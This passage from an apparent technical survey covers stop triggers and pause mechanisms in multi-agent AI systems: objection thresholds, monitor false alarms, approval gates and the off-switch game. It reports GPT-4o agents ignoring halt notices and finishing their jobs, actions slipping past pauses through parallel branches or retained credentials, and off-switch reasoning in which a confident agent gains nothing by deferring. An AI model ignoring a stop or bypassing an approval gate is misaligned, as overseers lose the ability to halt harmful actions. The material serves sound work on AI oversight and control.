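The threshold is a version of Chow's reject option, a 1957 rule for classifiers that may hand a case over instead of answering. The classifier hands a case over when its chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from handing over divided by the loss from an error. Here, handing over means pausing. If a pause causes a loss of *C* whether or not the action is harmful, letting a harmful action through causes a total loss of *C* + *L*, and Chow's rule gives the same threshold.

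*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) states the rule in terms of evidence. An agent should compare how likely its evidence would be if the action were harmful with how likely it would be if the action were harmless. In the $50,000 example, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, the auditor should object once its evidence is about four times as likely if the action is harmful as if it is harmless. Qian concludes that a system needs to be able to change its threshold when the stakes change.

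He also proves that no threshold can help an agent that lacks the relevant information. If a safe action and a harmful one look identical to the agent, it will let both through equally often. An auditor that sees only a request labelled "final clean-up" is in this position. Making it more suspicious would raise its false-alarm rate on identical-looking safe actions by exactly as much as it raised the rate at which it caught harmful ones.

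#### If the reviewer can make mistakes

The formula so far assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. Let *s* be the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, *w* the chance that the reviewer cancels a good one, and *W* the extra loss when that happens. The threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *wW*) / (*s*(*C* + *L*) + *wW*).

If the reviewer stops 80% of harmful actions and wrongly cancels 5% of good ones, at a cost of $1,000 per wrong cancellation, the auditor's threshold for pausing rises from a 0.40% to a 0.62% chance that the action is harmful. An agent needs stronger suspicion to justify a pause when the reviewer is less reliable, and a pause is never justified if the reviewer approves everything.

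#### If other agents could have objected

The threshold is also set as if only one agent could object. When five agents read the same evidence and estimate *p* separately, the most pessimistic estimate determines whether the any-one rule pauses the action. If every agent applies the threshold to its own estimate, the group will pause too often.

In principle, an agent can correct for this. Its objection makes a difference only if nobody else objects, so it should estimate the risk of harm assuming the others stay silent. With the error rates above, four independent agents all stay silent about 0.8% of the time when an action is harmful and 92% of the time when it is harmless, so their silence divides the odds of harm by about 114. An agent that had put the risk at 4% would lower its estimate to about 0.04%, well below the auditor's threshold.

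But relying on this correction is dangerous. If the other four have never seen the preservation notice, their silence is no evidence about it, and the auditor should keep its original estimate. The others may also be silent because they are making the same correction, in which case their miss rates are higher than 30%. It would be safer to have each agent report its own estimate and have the harness combine them.

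### Faulty agents and silent agents

Besides making ordinary errors, an agent may object to everything because of a corrupted file, or never object because an attacker has changed its instructions. If a pause requires *k* objections from *n* agents, fewer than *k* faulty agents cannot force a pause on their own. A pause is still possible with up to *n* − *k* silent agents, as long as all the others recognise the harm and object.

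| Objections needed from five agents | False objectors the system can tolerate | Silent agents the system can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

The number of false objectors and the number of silent agents that a system can tolerate always add up to *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of agents. With a fixed number of agents, a designer can therefore only increase one tolerance by reducing the other. A system needs at least six agents to tolerate two false objectors and three silent agents at once.

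If any one of the five agents can pause the work (*k* = 1), a faulty agent can stall all of it, but if all five must agree (*k* = 5), one silent agent can prevent every pause. An agent that objects to everything is easier to find, because the harness records who raised each stop. A silent agent looks like one that has found nothing wrong, so the company may not discover the fault until after a harmful action. This is a reason to prefer a low *k* if the company can quickly replace or restrict a faulty agent.

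The table counts faults, and one fault can affect several agents. If three copies of one model read the same poisoned document, one attack can make all three object, and a majority rule then gives no protection. Hu and Qu's panel failed this way when a single shared message flipped the majority verdict on every harmless text.

### Thresholds for one action and for a whole job

Most measurements of the drawbacks of alarms come from monitors that watch a single agent. These measurements are still relevant to stop triggers because false alarms add up across the steps of a job as they do across the agents in a group.

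In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, and was instructed never to share it. A second agent spent up to 20 rounds asking for it. Raghav trained a probe to predict whether the first agent's next output would contain the secret. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and Raghav set this one's threshold so that it flagged 5% of outputs in ordinary conversations.

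In tests on the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 outputs that leaked the secret (82%). It flagged 5.5% of outputs in conversations where the agent never gave in. Those conversations had a median length of 23 outputs, and 59% of the conversations contained at least one flag. If flags had been independent, about 69% would have contained one, based on the formula 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the flag rate per output and *n* is the number of outputs. The actual share was lower because flags tended to occur in the same conversations.

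If a flag only pauses one output for review, the reviewer has to look at about one output in 20, but if it stops the agent, most of the harmless conversations end early. Raghav therefore also tried a stricter threshold, at which about one harmless conversation in 20 contained a flag, but the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaking conversations.

Requiring a second detector to agree did not help. The best combination caught 9 of the 38 leaks at the same strict setting, because the second detector, which read text instead of activations, missed most of them. Raghav concludes that a flagged output should go to a reviewer with different information.

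False alarms accumulate across both agents and steps, and the two effects multiply. If five independent agents each check all 23 steps of a job with a 2% false-alarm rate per step, only about 10% of harmless jobs will finish without a pause. At these rates, pausing a single action for a quick review is much easier to tolerate than stopping an agent or a workflow.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) set their threshold for the whole run from the start. Their monitor is a small language model that reads a coding agent's three most recent steps and estimates whether the run will fail. A single score above the threshold ends the run, so they took the highest score from each successful run in their calibration data and chose a threshold that would stop at most 5% of those runs.

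The threshold did not transfer reliably to new tasks. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the monitor wrongly stopped only 1% of GPT-5.6 Luna runs that would have succeeded, but it caught only 5% of the failing ones. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, it wrongly stopped 28% of the same model's successes and caught about half of its failures. The false-alarm rate a company sees in use may therefore be very different from the rate measured in testing.

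Checking costs money even when it raises no alarm. Liang and colleagues compared their small monitor with larger general-purpose models. On SWE-bench Verified, three GPT models raised the cost per solved task by 8% to 117%. Claude Opus 5 recognised failures better than any other monitor in the study, but it raised the cost by about a third. The small monitor cost about $0.00024 per check, and the GPT models cost 9 to 74 times as much. At those prices, having five agents each check 100,000 actions would cost about $120 with the small monitor and between $1,100 and $8,800 with the GPT models.

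### When an accurate alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out how many false alarms a robot monitor can afford. In their simulations, an alarm stopped a robot arm, reset the scene and started a new attempt. If a fraction *q* of attempts would fail, the break-even false-alarm rate has the form

*f*\* = (*q* / (1 − *q*)) × (*S* / *K*),

where *S* is the average cost saved per failing attempt and *K* is the cost of a false alarm. Above this rate, it is cheaper never to intervene.

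One of the robot policies failed on 13.7% of attempts. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when little time was left to save. With one reset as the unit, the monitor saved about 0.08 per failure and lost about 1.24 per false alarm. It would therefore have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and the timing of the false alarms.

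False alarms were less expensive when an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a reset. The extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor clearly beat leaving the main policies alone. One monitor did save money on some deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often.

These break-even rates are too strict for the auditor. All the failures in the simulations were timeouts, so an alarm could only save time, whereas pausing the deletion could prevent a lawsuit. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a miss costs 250 times as much as a false pause, as in the $50,000 example, the same formula gives a break-even rate of about 25%, well above the any-one rule's 9.6%.

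That makes the any-one rule better than having no trigger, but not necessarily better than other rules. With the same relative weighting of missed and false alarms, the two-objection rule has a much lower expected loss if the agents are independent and see the same evidence, but the any-one rule has the lower loss if only one agent can see each harm.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, examined a different limit on an alarm's value. Suppose half of an agent's attempts would fail and a monitor classifies 90% of attempts correctly. An alarm abandons the attempt and starts again, and the new attempt succeeds with probability *r*. Correct alarms affect 45% of attempts and false alarms 5%, so the success rate changes by

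0.45*r* − 0.05(1 − *r*) = 0.5*r* − 0.05.

If *r* is 80%, the success rate rises by 35 percentage points. If *r* is 10%, the alarm doesn't change the success rate, and if *r* is zero, meaning a restart cannot succeed, the rate falls by five points. In that last case, even a perfect monitor would produce no extra successes, although it could save the work of finishing attempts that would fail anyway.

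This is a calculation, but Jain and Vedam's experiments also suggest that restarts are unreliable. Using a coding agent's attempts at software problems, they compared restarting after 16 model calls with letting an attempt run for 30. Restarting raised the success rate by 2.3 points with one model, but that gain came from a single failed attempt. The same rule lowered the success rate by 42.3 points with another model.

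For a stop trigger, the result applies to the work after the pause. If the company cancels the deletion and the planner cannot find another way to retire the old table, the migration remains unfinished, but the company still has its evidence. A pause that prevents harm is valuable even if the task fails, unlike an alarm meant only to help an agent finish.

### Guarantees about false alarms

A designer might want a guarantee on the false-alarm rate as well as an estimate. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a monitor that learns simple rules from past runs, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool failed". The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises at each step where a rule applies and falls at each step where none does. It intervenes when the score reaches 1/*α*, which is 100 if the designer chooses *α* = 0.01.

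If the rules' expected frequency stays below a chosen reference level in all but a fraction *ε* of harmless runs, the chance of wrongly stopping a harmless run is at most *α* + *ε*. When the monitor learns its rules and reference level from data, the bound has extra terms and holds only with a chosen level of confidence. A corresponding bound applies to missed alarms.

The guarantee for learned rules depends on the assumptions that future runs do not differ systematically from past runs of the same kind and that removing one run from the training data does not change the monitor's behaviour much. The first assumption could easily fail in a multi-agent system, because replacing one agent changes the messages that all the others receive.

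Chen and colleagues tested the method on a coding agent, using 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. With so few successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The score needs at least 73 steps to reach 100 at the settings they used. Such a monitor could stop an agent that has been going wrong for some time, but it would be too slow to catch a single bad deletion.

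Under the any-one rule, the group's false-alarm rate cannot exceed the sum of its members' rates, however their errors are correlated. A company that wants at most 1% false pauses from five agents can require each agent to stay below 0.2%. The group's miss rate is guaranteed only to be no higher than that of its best member. Five agents that each miss 30% of harmful actions might together miss almost none, or they might still miss 30%.

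### Measurements in groups

No published study appears to measure false alarms and misses in a group where every member can stop the work. The closest is *The More the Better?* (2026), which compared a single agent with a team of three on a financial review task. All the agents used the same model, and the team divided six requirements among its members. The team found more defects than the single agent but also raised more false alarms on material known to be clean. When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, the two effects largely cancelled out.

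The any-one calculation predicts a change in this direction. A possible explanation is that dividing the work made the system more likely to object without making it better at telling good material from bad. An exploratory analysis in the study was consistent with this explanation but did not establish it. The study gives no estimate of how often several agents would miss the same harmful action, because its agents checked different requirements and could not pause anything.

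A direct test would give every agent the same series of actions, including a known number of harmful ones, and record each agent's objections before it could read the others'. The experimenters would need to count the harmful actions that every agent missed, because they couldn't calculate this number from the agents' individual error rates alone.

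## Making sure a paused action does not happen

After the auditor objects, the harness can send the database agent a message telling it to stop, or it can block the deletion until a reviewer decides. A message is easier to add because the agent already reads text, but it works only if the agent notices it and obeys.

### Asking an agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* measured how often agents obey a notice to stop. Each agent had the harmless job of checking a real server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then writing a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice came at the end of a command's output in half of the runs and as a separate message in the conversation in the other half.

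No agent stopped in any of the 40 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was nearly all of the remaining work. When the halt notice was in a command's output, no agent mentioned it. When it was a separate message, all 20 agents acknowledged it but finished the job anyway. The study counted any further command as a failure, so some agents may have been wrapping up rather than defying the halt. That distinction matters little for the old customer table, because one more command is enough to delete it.

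Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same server, with the notice in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. So a company can't assume that a halt message that works with one model will work with another.

Most of these models were old when the study appeared in 2026, and newer ones may do better. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the agents carried out none of 300 denied actions. But not taking a denied action is probably easier than abandoning a job halfway. In the halt study, four models withdrew in 82.5% of runs when the server sent the request to leave before they had begun.

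The study also tested an interceptor, which is software that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. It read the result of every tool call and ended the agent's loop as soon as it found the halt notice. On a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped all 120 runs that had a halt notice and none of the 60 that didn't. Without it, the agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs (23%), and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The perfect score shows that the code worked, and it follows from the design because the model never gets another turn after the halt notice.

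This interceptor reacts to any matching text in a tool's output, so a stop trigger would need one that looks for the auditor's authenticated stop message instead. The interceptor also works only between commands, so ending the agent's loop does not cancel a deletion command the harness has already sent.

### What a pause has to guarantee

A stop must come before an action's commit point. Khan counts an action as having happened only when it reaches this point, so preparing an email or asking for permission to send it does not count. For a payment, the commit point is the request that collects the money. Many databases let a program delete a table and undo the deletion until it sends a final commit command. That command is the commit point, and afterwards only a backup can restore the table.

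Some actions have more than one commit point. A shop may first reserve money on a customer's card and later collect it. Khan treats these as separate actions that can each be held and reviewed. If a reviewer approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the reservation remains until somebody cancels it. The designer should therefore make sure the decision covers the irreversible step.

Khan sets out four guarantees that people reasonably expect from a pause or a stop:

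1. No action under the pause takes effect before the decision.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. A resumed action takes effect at most once.
4. After the system reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

All four describe only what must not happen, so a system with no expiry default could satisfy them and still hold the deletion forever if no reviewer ever decided.

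Khan tested whether six existing frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, keep these guarantees. The tests used small programs without a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each program recorded exactly when an action took effect.

| Framework | Parallel action during a pause | Repeated action on resume | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
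| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but it reports the timeout late |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate for an action to bypass. The other five frameworks have an approval gate, and all five failed the first test. The five include only four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph.

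### How a parallel action gets past a pause

Agent frameworks often run several branches of a job at once. In the five frameworks with a gate, a pause suspends only the branch that raised it and lets the others finish their current work. This is a serious problem for a stop trigger because an objecting agent often runs in parallel with the agent whose action it contests, so that action can still go ahead.

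Suppose the company builds the auditor's stop trigger from the framework's own pause function. The migration could then go wrong as follows:

1. The planner starts the final step with two parallel branches. The auditor checks the plan against its legal files while the database agent prepares the deletion.
2. The auditor finds the preservation notice and calls the pause function.
3. The framework suspends the auditor's branch. The database agent's branch is still running, and it deletes the table.
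4. The framework reports that the job is paused and shows the auditor's objection to the company's lawyer.
5. The lawyer rejects the deletion, but the table is already gone.

A faster reviewer would not help, because in Khan's tests the parallel action finished before the framework handed control back to any program that could have delivered a decision. In one demonstration, the action was a real web request, which arrived about half a second before an automated rejection.

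Even a pause on the right branch can leave parallel branches running. If the framework holds the table's deletion while a parallel branch erases the backups, the lawyer can save the table but not the backups.

Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still take effect during a pause. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the pause in the same step did. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. A company can therefore protect the deletion by scheduling it after the auditor's check, though the database agent then has to wait.

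Khan argues that a framework has only three options when a pause and another action share a step. It can make the other action wait, which gives up the speed of running them in parallel. It can let the action go ahead, which breaks the pause. Or it can run both branches but require every action to get permission from a component that tracks the pause.

*Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on the LangChain forum, describes the same problem in LangGraph. A developer, gui, asked how a safety check could immediately stop a multi-agent system running in parallel with it. The reply said that LangGraph's pause function never cancels a parallel branch. Raising an ordinary error does cancel it, but anything the branch has already sent stays sent. An error also ends the run instead of pausing it, so it would be a poor substitute for the auditor's stop. The reply recommended running the check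 first if even a short leak would be unacceptable.

### Repeated and late actions

Approval can cause a different failure in LangGraph, which reruns an interrupted step from the beginning when the run resumes. Suppose the database agent's last step adds the day's final orders to the new database and then pauses for approval to delete the old table. If the lawyer approves the deletion the next morning, the step starts over and adds the orders a second time.

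LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns developers about this in its documentation and advises them to put such actions after the pause or make them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing further. For example, the database agent could check that an order's number is not already in the database before adding the order. The frameworks from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid the problem by storing finished work and reusing it when a run resumes.

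LangChain also advises developers to recheck prices, stock and policies after a long pause. The approval itself needs rechecking too. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes recording what a person approved and checking that record at the commit point. It points out that GitHub's branch protection ties an approval to specific code changes but not to the evidence the reviewer saw. For the deletion, the harness could void the lawyer's approval if anyone had changed the table or the preservation notice since she looked at them.

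Cancelling a run can fail to stop a tool because the cancellation never reaches it. All five Python frameworks that Khan tested can run a tool on a worker thread, a separate line of execution in the same program. When a user cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports success, but the thread keeps running and its action takes effect. Python tools written to be interruptible did stop in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even the equivalent tools kept running, because JavaScript cannot interrupt that kind of operation once it has started. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, passes cancellations only to tools that support them.

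A timeout can create the same false impression. If the harness waits 30 seconds for the deletion and then reports a failure, the tool may still delete the table a second later. By then the planner may have told the auditor that the table is safe. OpenAI's framework avoids this by not allowing timeouts on tools it cannot interrupt. CrewAI makes the caller wait until the work is finished before reporting the timeout.

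Moving to software that handles crashes better solves only part of this problem. Khan ran the tests on Temporal, which records long jobs so that they can survive crashes. Temporal did not repeat completed work, but one branch of a job could still act while a parallel branch waited for approval. Tools that did not regularly report back to Temporal also kept running after a cancellation. Temporal's guarantees do not rule out either behavior, so Khan does not count them as violations.

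### How often it happens with real models

The first tests used no language models, so they show what the frameworks allow but not how often it happens. To measure the frequency, Khan ran LangGraph with four models on three tasks, 100 times for each model on each task. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the job was waiting for approval.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
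|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Khan chose the three tasks because models had tended to request a risky action and a harmless lookup together when doing them, so the overall rate of 18% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Whenever a model made both requests together, the experiment put the risky action on a branch parallel to the pause, and the action always went through. The figures therefore mainly measure how often each model makes several requests at once.

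The models were more orderly on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude used tools in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The models often looked up several things at once but mostly made changes one at a time. They requested changes in 71 turns and never requested a lookup in the same turn as a change. Claude never requested two changes together, while GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 turns that involved a change.

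The type of task also matters. When a job had two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are common in τ-bench, where 60 of the 165 reference solutions need at least two changes.

A single model's careful habits also offer little protection in a multi-agent system. Even if the database agent always makes one change at a time, the auditor, coder and tester may be running in parallel with it because the planner has divided the work among them.

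Khan also looked for real incidents and found 13 public reports of related failures in three projects. Six involved repeated work after resuming, five involved several branches pausing at once, and two involved cancellation. None described an action taking effect while a person was deciding. Users may have missed such cases or blamed the tool, but for now the evidence that this happens comes from experiments.

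### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is a small separate program, called SoundGate, that every action has to pass. A wrapper around each tool sends the gate a request before the tool acts. The request names the run, the action and whether it needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, block the action.
2. If the gate has released this action before, block it as a duplicate.
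3. If a reviewer has rejected this action, block it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. The framework still lets parallel branches run during a pause, so other branches can continue to read data and prepare their next actions, but the database agent's branch now sends the gate a request instead of deleting the table. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, no action took effect before the decision.

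Like other approval gates, Khan's design holds only the actions that somebody has marked beforehand. To work as a stop trigger, it would have to hold every irreversible action briefly so that the other agents have time to object.

The gate identifies an action by its run and a label from the wrapper, so it would treat the same deletion under a new label as a new action. Withdrawing permission to change the table blocks the deletion under any label.

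Blocking duplicates can also stop an approved action from happening. If the database agent crashes after the gate releases the deletion but before the command runs, the gate will block the next attempt, and the deletion won't happen until someone notices. Models can lose track of approved work too. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, agents failed to complete 7 of 300 approved actions, sometimes because they asked again for permission they already had. If an action is irreversible, failing to do it is usually safer than doing it twice.

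#### What the proofs cover

Khan checked the gate's rules with several formal methods. The program TLC searched every possible sequence of events in small versions of the system, the largest with about 75 million states, and found no violation. A separate proof extended the result to any number of runs and actions. These checks apply to a mathematical model of the rules, not the running program.

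To check that the program matched the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both, and their answers never differed. Another tool checked how the real code behaved when two threads used it at once. This is strong evidence that the program is correct, but not a proof. The work found two bugs that earlier tests had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice.

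The proofs do not cover the wrappers, the operating system or the reviewer's judgement. They also assume that every action goes through the gate.

#### What the gate costs

The gate's delay is too small to be an obstacle. A request to a gate on the same computer took about 0.05 milliseconds, or roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when the gate saved each decision to disk before answering. In 20 customer-service episodes lasting 30 to 40 seconds each, the gate added about 1 millisecond per change and released all 20 legitimate changes. Twenty changes are too few to show that the gate never blocks good work.

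The wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but it is harder for a developer to find every tool that can change something and wrap it. The wrappers must also block actions whenever the gate is down, because otherwise there would be no protection during an outage.

#### Why one open path is enough to defeat it

If the database agent keeps the database password, it can delete the table without going through the gate. *Guarded Commits* likewise argues that, for software changes, only the program that checks approvals must hold the credential, because an agent could otherwise bypass it. In the migration, the password should therefore move from the database agent to the program that runs approved commands.

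The operating system can block other ways around the gate. Khan restricted the tools' network access so that they could reach only the gate. A tool without a wrapper then failed with an error instead of bypassing the gate unnoticed. The restriction did not cover changes to shared files or messages between programs on the same computer, so Khan blocked those with separate rules.

These restrictions apply only to the programs a company remembers to put under them, so a forgotten clean-up script remains a danger.

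#### How far to trust the results

*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by Khan, an independent researcher working alone. Khan repeated the framework tests in at least three computing environments, and the programs are small enough for others to check. The results apply to particular releases from 2026, and later versions may behave differently.

The frameworks' maintainers do not appear to have replied to the paper publicly. LangGraph's maintainers had already opened an issue about several branches pausing at once, and they have fixed part of it. In its documentation for a later release than Khan tested, LangChain still describes a pause as suspending the whole workflow and doesn't warn that a parallel branch may act in the meantime. The forum answer to gui suggests that letting parallel branches continue is deliberate. Khan accepts that it might be and claims only that people who click "reject"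 would expect something else.

### Stopping an action halfway

A gate can block an action only before it starts. If the auditor objects while a long operation is under way, the harness must finish the operation, reverse it or leave it incomplete.

Stopping an action partway through and leaving it there can be the worst choice. For example, to move customers to a new database, the database agent closes the old one to new orders, copies the last orders across and then opens the new one. The move normally takes two minutes. If the harness freezes everything after the first step, nobody can buy anything until the reviewer decides.

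Suppose the company loses $3,000 for every hour it cannot take orders, and a review takes two hours. The auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that finishing will cause a loss of $50,000. Reopening the old database would cost $500 in staff time.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Freeze and wait for the reviewer | $6,000 |
| Finish the switch | $2,500 |
| Reopen the old database | $500 |

Reopening the old database is the best choice here. If that were impossible, finishing would be better than freezing as long as the chance of the loss was below 12%. (This assumes that the reviewer decides correctly.)

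The planner should mark safe stopping points before the work begins, and the harness should enforce them, so that the database agent does not make this calculation by itself in the middle of the job. An agent that tends to finish its task after being told to stop could easily conclude that finishing is safer. The halt rules in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* similarly allow an agent to take only the smallest step needed to reach a safe state, and under them an unfinished task is not a reason to continue.

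A safe intermediate state is one where the system can wait a long time without much harm. The company could create one by saving new orders in a queue that either database can process later. Customers could then keep buying during the switch, and a two-hour pause would only delay their orders.

#### Undoing what has already happened

When no safe waiting state exists, the harness may be able to use compensation, meaning a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a payment. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that decides when an agent's actions become final. It handles them according to how easily they can be undone:

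- Reversible actions run immediately. If the job fails, the system compensates for them, starting with the ones that depend on the others.
- Actions that can wait, such as changes to a local file, stay in temporary storage until the job succeeds.
- Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, also wait until the end.

In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email. The migration could likewise copy records first, since the system can remove the copies, and leave the customer emails and the deletion until last. If an agent objected during the copying, nothing irreversible would have happened yet.

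In one test, Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. In another, where 30% of tool calls failed at random, it completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Most alternatives managed 7% or less, but one simpler method, which restores a saved state and repeats the work, reached 53%. The tests involved faults, not objections from other agents, and they depended on someone having classified each action correctly.

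Compensation also may not fully reverse an action. Cancelling a hotel booking may incur a fee, and a refund can fail. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore have their system report which actions it undid, which it could not undo and which irreversible ones it had already carried out. A reviewer needs the same list, because "cancelled" alone could suggest that nothing had happened.

Many agent systems cannot undo outside effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that undoing such effects is the rarest form of recovery. Restoring an agent's memory is much easier, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that this does not restore the outside world. If the harness reset the database agent to its state before the deletion, the table would still be missing, and the agent would no longer know that it had deleted it.

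Tools rarely provide the information needed to judge whether an action can be reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that the usual labels show whether an action is destructive, but not how to reverse it, who may do so, what reversing it costs or how long it can still be reversed. The planner in the migration would need all of this information before counting a step as reversible.

Even a successful reversal may not repair the harm. If the auditor finds that the company has copied personal data to a forbidden country, deleting the copies does not change the fact that the data was there. For this reason, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes compensation as weaker than prevention for payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions.

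Another agent may also object to the compensation itself, such as deleting the half-copied customer records. *POLAR* (2026) criticises several recovery systems for letting people inspect a reversal only after it has run. The auditor's stop should therefore hold any compensation that would destroy data, so the reviewer can inspect it first.

Designers can sometimes avoid these difficulties by making an irreversible action reversible for a while. The database agent could rename the old table and remove everyone's access, then delete it 30 days later. The new commit point would be a month away, which would give the auditor time to find the notice and the lawyer time to read it. The company would keep the personal data for another month, so this is unsuitable where the law requires immediate erasure.

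## Why an agent would accept being stopped

A gate holds the deletion whether or not the database agent is willing to wait. But if the company forgets to put a tool behind the gate, a pause stops the agent from using that tool only if the agent accepts the pause. An agent may accept because it expects the reviewer to decide better than it would. Designers can also give it preferences or rules that make it stop even when it expects stopping to lead to a worse result.

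### The off-switch game for the deletion

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent can act, switch itself off or wait for a human to decide. The agent's goal is to benefit the human, so both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the action is worth. Switching off is worth 0.

For the contested deletion, the human becomes the reviewer, and switching off means withdrawing the request. Suppose the database agent thinks the deletion is worth +10 with probability 0.8, because it saves storage and removes personal data, and −20 with probability 0.2, because it destroys evidence. If *p* is the chance that the reviewer decides correctly, the agent's options have these values:

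- Act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Withdraw the request: 0
- Wait: 0.8 × 10*p* − 0.2 × 20(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 4

A perfect reviewer makes waiting worth 8, because the company gets the full benefit of a good deletion and avoids a bad one. If the reviewer is right with probability *p*, waiting is worth 12*p* − 4. Acting is worth 4, so waiting is better only if the reviewer is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the delay reduces the value of waiting by 2, to 12*p* − 6, the reviewer must be right more than five-sixths of the time.

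The required accuracy rises with the agent's confidence.

| Agent's confidence that the deletion is good | Value of acting at once | Reviewer accuracy at which waiting breaks even | The same with a delay cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 4 | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 7 | 82% | 100% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 90% | No reviewer is good enough |
| 100% | 10 | 100% | No reviewer is good enough |

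An agent that is certain it is right never gains by waiting for review, because a perfect reviewer would only confirm its choice and an imperfect one might block it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for their off-switch game. They also prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or abandoning the action, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

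Whether an agent should wait also depends on how much it could lose by acting. If waiting loses 2 units of value and acting could lose 20, an agent that is more than 90% confident in its action should not wait, even for a perfect reviewer. If acting could lose 2,000, the agent should wait for that reviewer unless it is more than 99.9% confident.

#### Different kinds of reviewer error

A single number for accuracy hides the difference between blocking good actions and approving bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the two rates differ. Let *a* be the chance that the reviewer approves a good deletion and *b* the chance that the reviewer rejects a harmful one. With no delay cost, waiting beats acting when

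2*a* + *b* > 2.

An agent would accept being stopped by a reviewer who catches every harmful deletion if that reviewer approves at least half of the good ones, but the required approval rate rises to three-quarters if the reviewer catches only half of the harmful deletions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model of error assumes that the human mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is

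Δ = *σ*²*E* − |*μ*|*P*.

*P* is the chance that the human overrides the agent's best guess, and *E* measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value. If the human presses the switch at random, a press carries no information about that value, so *E* is zero and the agent can only lose by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making agents very uncertain so that they always wait, although the formula might suggest doing so. They argue that an agent that underrates its own evidence produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

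The game also assumes that the agent cares about the company's benefit. If training has taught the database agent to value only a finished migration, it will count the deletion as a gain even when the deletion destroys evidence. It will then behave like the agent in the last row of the table, which is certain, no matter how good the lawyer is.

### When another agent calls the pause

In the off-switch game, the human who can press the switch also judges the action. In a multi-agent system, the auditor objects and the lawyer decides, so the database agent has to estimate how reliable each one is. The auditor's reliability affects how strongly its objection suggests that the deletion is harmful, and the lawyer's reliability affects whether waiting for a decision will help.

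The next table starts from the same 20% chance of harm and updates it after an objection. There is no delay cost.

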